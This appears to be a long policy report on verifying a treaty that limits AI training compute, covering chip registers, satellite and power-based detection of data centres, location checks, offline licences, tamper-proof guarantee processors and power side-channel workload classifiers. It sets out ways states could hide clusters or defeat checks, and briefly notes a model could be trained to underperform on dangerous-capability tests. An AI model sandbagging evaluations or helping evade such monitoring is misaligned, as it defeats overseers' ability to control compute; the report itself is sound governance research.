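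Epoch AI estimated who owns 15.7 million chips from sales data, without anyone tracking the chips from the factory to their owners. It starts with the sales that Nvidia and other companies report, then divides them among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. For instance, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses outside estimates to split that half between them. This method gives an estimated total for each company, but no serial numbers or addresses for the chips.

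Epoch AI has also identified the facilities that hold about 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. It looks for land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. Official documents can be misleading. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found the two sources did not always match.

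The 15% figure understates what a government could find, because Epoch AI searched only for large facilities and used only public sources. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so the United States could locate most of it by ordering them to report where it is.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a cluster could be larger. Epoch AI's figures leave out smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government could also hide chips with a known owner by helping the owner file a false declaration.

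### Power, heat and satellite pictures

Running chips are harder to hide than stored ones because they use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for facilities that run H100s with no attempt at concealment. The figures for the largest facility size are scaled up from those for the next largest.

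| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Sites with similar power use or cooling | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | many cooling towers or large chillers | aluminium smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines | yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | factories, large hospitals and universities | mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | doubtful |
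| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few small outdoor units | millions of ordinary commercial buildings | no |

A site with 100,000 H100s needs its own substation and large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. MIRI's notes on *If Anyone Builds It* describe such sites as hard to hide, and newspapers have reported on many of them.

Cooling towers are the best clue to a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They get rid of heat by evaporating water and make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

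Smaller facilities lack this clue. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also sit on the roofs of hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with outdoor units like those of any office. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but still see only the outside of the building, and they must either get permission to enter the country's airspace or fly there secretly.

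Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, which tend to use about the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 MW. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses have similar electricity bills. Inspectors would also need electricity companies to share their records.

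Domestic authorities could use sales records to find chips whatever the building looks like, by comparing each owner's declaration with the records of chipmakers, server companies and distributors. Scher and colleagues rate this as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16, where chips may have passed through several small resellers. Suppliers of other equipment can help too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres buy many specialised components besides the chips.

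Informants are also more likely at large sites. Building and running a data centre with 100,000 chips takes electricians, cooling engineers, guards and software staff, and any of them might talk. A hundred H100s fill 13 servers, which a handful of people could buy and run. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect less information from smaller facilities. But Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as equally useful to foreign inspectors at every size from 100,000 chips down to 16, though they don't test this.

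### How good is the evidence for the 10 MW limit?

The claim that satellites can find a site with 10,000 H100s depends largely on one experiment. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They do not report how many were above 10 MW, so the perfect score for that group could come from a handful of sites.

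Four misses are too few to locate the limit precisely. The largest was 3.2 MW, so the limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, and a better program or sharper pictures might lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters as much as the detection rate in a search of a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one in a hundred ordinary buildings, a search of a million would produce 10,000 false alarms, and inspectors would have to rule out each one by other means.

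Newer chips make the 10 MW limit less useful because they do more work with the same power. By Nvidia's figures, a 10 MW facility could hold 4,000 Rubins, equal to about 35,000 H100s. A facility using Rubins would need about 2.8 MW to match the computing power of 10,000 H100s, less than the largest site that Clymer's program missed.

### Deliberate concealment

These estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the data centre. A state could put one underground, inside a military base or in an old factory that already has a large power supply. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had secretly converted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that satellites would also struggle to find underwater data centres, where the sea would carry away the heat.

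The owner could also generate its own electricity, so no power company would have a record of it. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more, and they think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of generating capacity, though with some difficulty. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans underground, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion, and the owner can dampen the vibration.

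A government could also hide its chips by splitting them between several sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run that needs 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. The data centres would lose time exchanging results over long distances, but a government could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. They conclude that a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, so inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of hunting for buildings.

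Koopmanschap and Barten similarly think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000.

### What a hidden cluster could do

How much this matters depends on the agreement's training limit. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach three of the proposed limits, using MIRI's assumption that it runs at half its peak 8-bit speed.

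| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 10^25 FLOP (Pause Button) | 10^27 FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |

Known detection methods are fairly well suited to enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a cheater would need tens of thousands of H100s to break it within a year, and a facility of that size is difficult, though not impossible, to hide. Under MIRI's lower limit, 1,000 H100s in an ordinary-looking building could complete a forbidden run in under two weeks. Scher and Thiergart's cheater could use one site with 5,000 chips instead of linking 20 sites, and finish in little more than two days.

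MIRI's 16-chip rule covers clusters far too small to detect from outside. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts. In its notes, MIRI describes clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and clusters of 10,000 as probably fairly easy. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects the search to become "quite difficult" below 100.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for leaving out what inspectors cannot detect. It allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. MIRI mentions the treaty as a model for tightening rules in stages, but MIRI's draft bans small undeclared clusters from the start and relies on other methods to find them.

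### Police powers and whistleblowers

According to MIRI, most of the search would happen inside each country, where the government has far more power to investigate than foreign states watching by satellite. It could make reporting compulsory, demand sales records, question data-centre technicians and raid suspicious buildings. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues consider such operations most useful for clusters of 100 chips or fewer, which satellites miss.

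Governments could also pay people to cooperate. They might buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into a monitored facility. Buying broken chips would keep repairers from fixing them for secret use. Universities and small companies would have little reason to risk prosecution if they could keep using their chips remotely.

Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest sites. On the first day, inspectors would go to every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to make sure nobody removed any chips. States would have ten days to bring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring and 100 days for those above 100. The smallest clusters covered by the agreement would take up to two years, although its articles give states only 120 days. Most chips are in a few large data centres, so this order would secure most of the computing power quickly,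 but it would also give the owners of smaller clusters plenty of time to hide them.

Police powers should work reasonably well against companies and individuals, but they would do little against a government that was cheating, because it would control the police, the sales records and the power company. MIRI concedes in its notes that international oversight of the domestic search may not be enough if a state tries to undermine it. The agreement would then depend on foreign intelligence, inspections of suspected sites and people willing to expose their own government.

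Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward, since states would sign an agreement like this only if fear of AI were widespread. They also argue that even a carefully divided secret project would involve many people. History gives this some support, but exposure can take many years. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need far fewer staff and could finish its work in two weeks.

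Controlling new chips would help, because nobody could then replace or enlarge a hidden stockpile. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored facility, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. MIRI expects AI chips to last a few years, but that is how long companies find them worth running. A cheating state could keep them running for longer. Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 9% of the chips in a year. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips with the same fault rate would still have about 620 working after five years.

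## Can an AI chip prove its location or refuse forbidden work?

Today's data-centre chips can give good evidence that they are within a certain distance of a known server, as long as their owners keep them connected. Manufacturers could probably also make chips stop working when a licence expires, though there is little evidence of how well this would withstand a determined state. Detecting and blocking a forbidden training run would require new hardware, most of which has not been built yet. These functions could make hidden chips less of a problem, because a stolen chip that needs a new licence every week is worth much less than one that runs for years without one.

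### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip in a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that the satellite signals often cannot get through the building's walls and that the chip's owner could fake them. Most proposals instead measure how long the chip takes to answer a message.

The chip holds a secret number, called a private key, that it uses to sign messages, much as a console maker signs games. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The landmark then stops the timer and checks that the right chip signed the right number. Because the number changes every time, the chip's owner cannot prepare a reply in advance.

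Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. The measured time covers the journey in both directions, so the chip can be no further away than half the distance a signal could travel in that time:

```
maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

10 milliseconds:   200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2  =  1,000 km
 2 milliseconds:   200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2  =    200 km
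```

If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip might be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Location is harder to prove in Hanoi, which is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a local landmark within about 1.3 milliseconds to show it had not crossed the border. Radio links and some newer cables carry signals at nearly the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. At that speed, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away.

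Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes statistical methods that use past delays to estimate the most likely location. These can be more precise, but they rely on the network behaving as usual. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could use fast private cables to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. That might fool a method based on typical delays, but a maximum distance calculated from the speed of light would still hold.

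### Delays, stolen keys and missing replies

A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. A delay therefore makes the chip look further away, and at 200 milliseconds it could be anywhere on Earth. AI Frontiers suggests treating such a vague result as a warning sign. Ordinary internet congestion can also cause it, so the landmark would have to repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

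A stolen key is more serious, because an ordinary computer near the landmark could use it to answer as the chip while the chip ran in another country. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia builds the key into the silicon and that removing it would take highly specialised tools. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each processor by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. The method recognised up to 100% of processors, though only in small-scale tests. An attacker who controlled a landmark could also falsify its measurements without touching any chip.

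A disconnected chip sends no reply, so regulators cannot tell whether it is broken, in a warehouse or on its way to a smuggler. They would need a register of where each chip should be, and inspectors to visit when one went missing. The test also cannot begin until someone installs the chip. In October 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Timed replies would not have caught servers in transit, though a register might have shown that they never came online.

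Visits can fail too. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had sent servers to China and shown inspectors non-working copies with serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works, and suggest that a signature from a running chip would be stronger proof than a sticker. Regulators could instead pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the removals would add little work, but embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise fakes.

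Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also describes a possible test in which neighbouring systems keep confirming that they are still together. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group. The test would not reveal where the group was, so it works best alongside landmarks.

### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged these options on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET found timed replies and physical inspections the most feasible. It found timed replies more robust than other electronic ways of locating chips, and also than inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to post chips in. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about posting chips in, which they rate as highly effective.

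CSET recommends combining timed replies with site visits to follow up suspicious results. Timed replies would cost less than visiting every site and would scale better as the number of chips grew. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

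Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the high end is only about the price of 370 H100s. An earlier IAPS proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Neither estimate includes the inspectors who would have to investigate the leads.

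CSET would let companies try different methods before the government chose one. One organisation should then be responsible for knowing where every chip belongs, even after several resales. Otherwise, each seller could claim that someone else was responsible for a missing chip. A certified third party should run the servers, since a manufacturer has a conflict of interest when one of its own customers is the suspect.

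### Licences that run out

A location check produces a lead, but the chip keeps working while someone investigates. Offline licensing would stop it automatically. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security and RAND proposed the idea in January 2024, and a few months later Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version:

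1. The owner sends the regulator the identification numbers of the chips, possibly with their location and purpose.
2. The regulator checks the application and issues a small file for each chip. It contains the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip, which needs no internet connection.
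4. When the chip starts, it first confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then checks that the licence has a valid signature, matches the chip and has a higher number than any licence already used.
5. The chip permanently records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there is none, it does no further computing.

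Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 running at about 1.8 billion cycles a second would use it up in 6.4 days. If a state moved 1,000 H100s to a secret site just after renewing their licences and ran them at half their peak speed, they would perform about 5.5×10^23 FLOP before stopping, just over half of MIRI's limit for a training run.

The length of the licence may depend on how much secure memory the chip has. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses that nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years would need licences lasting at least 18 days. The 1,000 hidden H100s could then finish a run of 10^24 FLOP almost a week before the licence expired. Petrie also describes a version that avoids this problem, in which the chip generates a new request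 whenever it starts and waits for the regulator to sign it. This version is more complicated, and each approval would still need a time limit in case the chip was left running.

The licences would also inconvenience honest owners. In the basic design, switching off a chip wastes the rest of its current allowance. If the regulator's computers failed, thousands of legal chips might stop. Owners could keep spare licences for emergencies, but cheats could save them up too. Petrie therefore suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old ones.

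That proof would come from remote attestation. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware and signs the fingerprint. A distant computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The signed report could also include the number of licences used. Attestation identifies the software controlling the chip, but does not by itself show whether the chip is training a chatbot or predicting the weather.

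Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. Under a treaty, this could stop one country from licensing its own secret project, though enough members acting together could also shut down everyone else's chips. The manufacturer's key needs the same protection, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that has no licence check.

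The biggest gap is chips that are already hidden, because their owners could never install the new firmware. Petrie suggests making the update compulsory, or requiring it for warranty coverage and for permission to buy more chips. This might persuade a cloud company, but a state that had already decided to cheat would ignore it.

### Counting operations and limiting links

Petrie's licences measure how long a chip runs, but not what it computes. He chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them. Enforcing a treaty that limited training would require counting operations and attributing them to a particular model. A thousand chips might each report 5×10^20 FLOP a month for two months. They could have trained two models with 5×10^23 FLOP each, which MIRI would allow with supervision, or one model in two stages, which would reach the banned total of 10^24 FLOP.

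A meter on each chip cannot distinguish these cases. A record would have to track the model's parameters across sessions, even if the developer moved them to other chips. Otherwise, the developer could save a half-trained model and declare it as new.

A limit on links would be simpler because it wouldn't depend on what the chips were computing. The H800's links were permanently slower, however many chips an owner connected. The alternative already described for data centres, with fast links inside a small group and a slow connection to the outside, would need chips that can identify one another. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale users. Each chip could prove its identity to the others and accept data only from members of its group. If the maximum were 16, a laboratory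 could use its chips in groups of up to that size without asking permission for every project.

A 16-chip limit would block some legal uses, such as Epoch AI's example of serving a leading open model on 72 chips wired together. Cloud companies would need permission for larger groups, and an inspector would have to check that they did not use them for forbidden training.

### Remote shutdown

With remote shutdown, an authority sends a signed command that stops the chip. This could be quicker than waiting for a licence to expire, but it works only if the command reaches the chip, so an owner can keep using the chip by disconnecting it. An offline licence still expires when the chip is disconnected.

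*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a related function, usually called geofencing, in which a chip would switch itself off or slow down if it moved to an unauthorised area. This would require a reliable way to locate the chip and a rule for what it does when the landmark doesn't respond. If the chip kept running, a smuggler could evade the restriction by unplugging the network cable, but if it stopped, a damaged cable could halt a legitimate data centre.

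Nvidia says its GPUs have no remote shutdown mechanism or built-in physical tracker, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Adding a shutdown command would give attackers a new target, because a thief who stole the shutdown key could stop every legal chip that accepted the command. Stealing the licensing key could instead let a thief keep forbidden chips running.

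### A second processor beside the chip

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put a small computer between the AI chip and everything else. Petrie and colleagues wrote it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The small computer, called a "guarantee processor", could read all data and instructions entering and leaving the AI chip. A tamper-proof case would hold both processors and the chip's memory.

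Suppose several states agreed to ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The guarantee processor on each chip would measure its share of a training run and send signed results to the other processors. Together they could produce a statement that the run had stayed below the limit, without revealing the exact total, the data or the model's design. They could also block the run if it exceeded the limit.

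The rules would be software, so whoever controlled them, whether the owner, a government or a group of states, could change them without replacing the chips. Each guarantee processor could require an update every three months, for example, and stop the AI chip if none arrived. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public so that rival states can inspect it for hidden functions. Those states would also need to monitor the factories to check that the chips made there match the public design.

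If the case detected an attempt to open it, it would erase the keys. It could also burn out fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The detector would work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A false alarm could still destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and enforce only simple rules. Counting operations is much easier than judging a model. They discuss stopping any training run whose model scores too highly on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer might train the model to do badly on the test. They call this a very difficult open problem.

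Such a guard could make other checks unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart note that adding location verification to a flexHEG would probably take less than a year, but that a strong enough flexHEG would make that verification pointless. If a chip reliably obeyed the same rules everywhere, inspectors would have little need to know which country it was in.

### What exists and what has to be built

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) divides the possible changes to an AI chip into software, firmware, retrofitted hardware and hardware built into the chip. The table combines the software and firmware changes, and its last column covers both hardware groups.

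| Function | On current chips | Possible with new firmware or software | Needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | demonstrated on the H100 | regular automatic checks | keys that resist a well-equipped attacker |
| Remote attestation | identity and firmware on recent Nvidia chips | reports on licences used | reliable evidence of physical tampering |
| Offline licensing | not in use | Petrie's minimal design | protection against state-level attacks |
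| Metering | clock cycles | signed totals for each chip | trustworthy totals for each model |
| Link limits | fixed speeds, as on the H800 | some restrictions, probably less secure | encrypted groups with a maximum size |
| Remote shutdown | none, according to Nvidia | a shutdown command | fuses that disable a chip after tampering |
| Flexible guarantees | some of the encryption and attestation | simple, less secure versions | guarantee processor and tamper-proof case |

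Location verification has the most practical evidence behind it. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype on H100s, and Nvidia has since developed software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already uses something similar for its own AI chips, according to two people cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet was trying to prevent theft from its own data centres, which is easier than monitoring chips held by a customer who might help divert them.

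Petrie estimated that a firmware version of offline licensing would take three months for a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version. Chips could have it within a year. He thought it would probably be simpler than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining because the chip would not need to recognise different kinds of work. These are rough guesses based on public documents, and his paper describes a design but does not test it.

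The estimates depend heavily on the adversary. A firmware check may be enough to deter a company that would lose its warranty and supplier if it cheated. Petrie also expects it to deter buyers who would have to modify thousands of chips one by one. For more secure hardware, he cites an estimate of two to four years from Aarne, Fist and Withers's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Petrie and colleagues want flexHEGs to withstand even highly motivated states, but do not promise that the first versions would.

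Researchers also disagree about whether the H100 can support licensing. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's documents that it probably has the necessary features, including protection against reinstalling old firmware. Scher and Thiergart think this protection is probably not secure enough, so licensing might have to wait for new chips. They expect timed location checks to take two to four years as well, whereas Avellar and Grunewald expect about one year. The shorter estimate fits a system meant to catch some smugglers, which can be useful even if others evade it.

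A treaty with a low training limit would need stronger protection than export controls do, because breaking the limit would take fewer chips. If an attack cost a hypothetical $5,000 a chip, it would add about 15% to the price of an H100. That would be a nuisance for someone equipping a data centre with 100,000 chips, who would pay an extra $500 million. A state that needed only 1,000 chips to break MIRI's limit would pay an extra $5 million.

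### The argument over feasibility

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Its sponsors said the technology already existed. Infobae reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the requirements were new and untested and might not be feasible.

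Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said they could of course do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software support the basic claim that chips can report a rough location. The industry's doubts are more persuasive about a system that has to work for every customer, including those trying to defeat it.

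Some critics object to the tracking even if it works. John Villasenor, who teaches engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in Marketplace's *Should the U.S. put location trackers on AI chips?* (2025) that many buyers would rightly dislike the surveillance. Those who could not get good American technology would have more reason to invest in their own. Jacob Feldgoise, who later co-wrote the CSET study, told Marketplace that trackers could deter smugglers. Both effects are plausible, and even a law-abiding buyer might prefer a chip that a foreign government could not monitor.

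Nvidia made a broader case against built-in controls in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a kill switch or secret access route would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read private communications and turned out to have security flaws. Reber accepted functions such as finding a lost phone because the owner chooses whether to switch them on.

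This argument is strongest against remote shutdown, where one stolen key could cause enormous damage, and much weaker against timed replies, which need not give anyone access to the chip's data. The bill's supporters also deny that it requires a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that could hinder the chip's functions, including a kill switch or geofencing.

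At the end of July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' demands for tracking and to claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did. Even so, the dispute shows a practical difficulty for a treaty, because China would probably reject an American control that it could not inspect, and the United States would have the same reason to distrust one from Huawei.

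### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install it on their servers, where it reads information such as temperature, power use and location and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program works with the H100's generation and the two after it, but checks signed proof of identity and configuration only on the two newer ones.

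Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a chip. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was also entirely voluntary at first, so smugglers could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted to become official partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

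On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to some AI cloud providers outside the United States. These providers must use Fleet Intelligence to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where, and Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a percent of the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

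The announcement makes it harder to argue that no company could track chips in practice, but it is unclear how well the system would catch smugglers. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how auditors would confirm a location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalties for customers who failed to comply. A chip's location also does not reveal who is renting it.

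### What the proposed laws would require

The Chip Security Act, which had not become law by early December 2026, might not add anything new to a chip. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time. Exporters would also have to report evidence of diversion or tampering. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, officials would study further security mechanisms, reassess them every year for three years and decide whether to require any.

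Later versions gave companies more choice. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists timed replies as one option alongside site audits and certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the bill heading into the 2026 defence package as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. A company might therefore comply through paperwork and site visits, which avoid the technical dispute but are easier to cheat than a signed reply from the chip.

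The Act would help officials find a smuggled chip but would not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to check its licence before connecting. In 2025 he proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting at all, which Tom's Hardware considered much harder than locating them. American law could impose such a rule on Nvidia and AMD, but Huawei's chips would not be covered unless China adopted a similar rule.

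## How could rival states check each other's compliance?

Inspectors could use existing methods to count the chips in a declared data centre or confirm that it was switched off. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could tell what a large data centre was computing if the state running it wanted to deceive them. Researchers have designed several methods for checking this and tested some components of those methods in 2026, mostly on single chips or in simulations.

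If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would suspect the other of cheating, since a secret model could bring a large military or commercial advantage. Neither would trust readings from chips the other had designed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, July 2025) points out that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Both governments would also refuse to show foreign inspectors their best models or their military work. Inspectors would therefore have to establish that no forbidden training had happened while seeing very little of what the chips had done.

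*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early scheme that later proposals draw on. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) Operators would keep their data and models private but save evidence of what each chip had done, and inspectors would check a random sample of that evidence. Newer proposals add sensors and other equipment that do not depend on the chips.

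### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors at a declared site would begin by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the register of declared chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately, because they require only people, access and security cameras, which would show whether anyone removed chips after the count.

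Inspectors would also examine some chips closely. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, but most methods leave damage that is very hard to hide. Seals on the cases would show whether anyone had opened them between visits. A government that did not want foreigners inside the building could have its staff remove the storage drives and send the selected servers to a neutral site.

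### Measuring power

Inspectors could infer what chips are doing by measuring the electricity they use. The operator's own software also reports power use, but a cheating operator could replay readings from permitted work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip running 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier trained on labelled recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from those recordings.

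Training is recognizable mainly because the chip repeatedly updates the model's parameters, which it never does during inference. Each update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the chip does little arithmetic and its power use dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference. The classifier still caught most of the disguised training, but it needed an extra test for the power dip to handle the hardest case. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

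Scher and Thiergart were otherwise doubtful about such methods, but thought they might be feasible if inspectors first got temporary access to the operator's code and recorded what the permitted work looked like. Kimpson (2026) tested a version of this idea on one H200 chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded only permitted work, then set an alarm for anything that looked different. The alarm detected all 188 sessions of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

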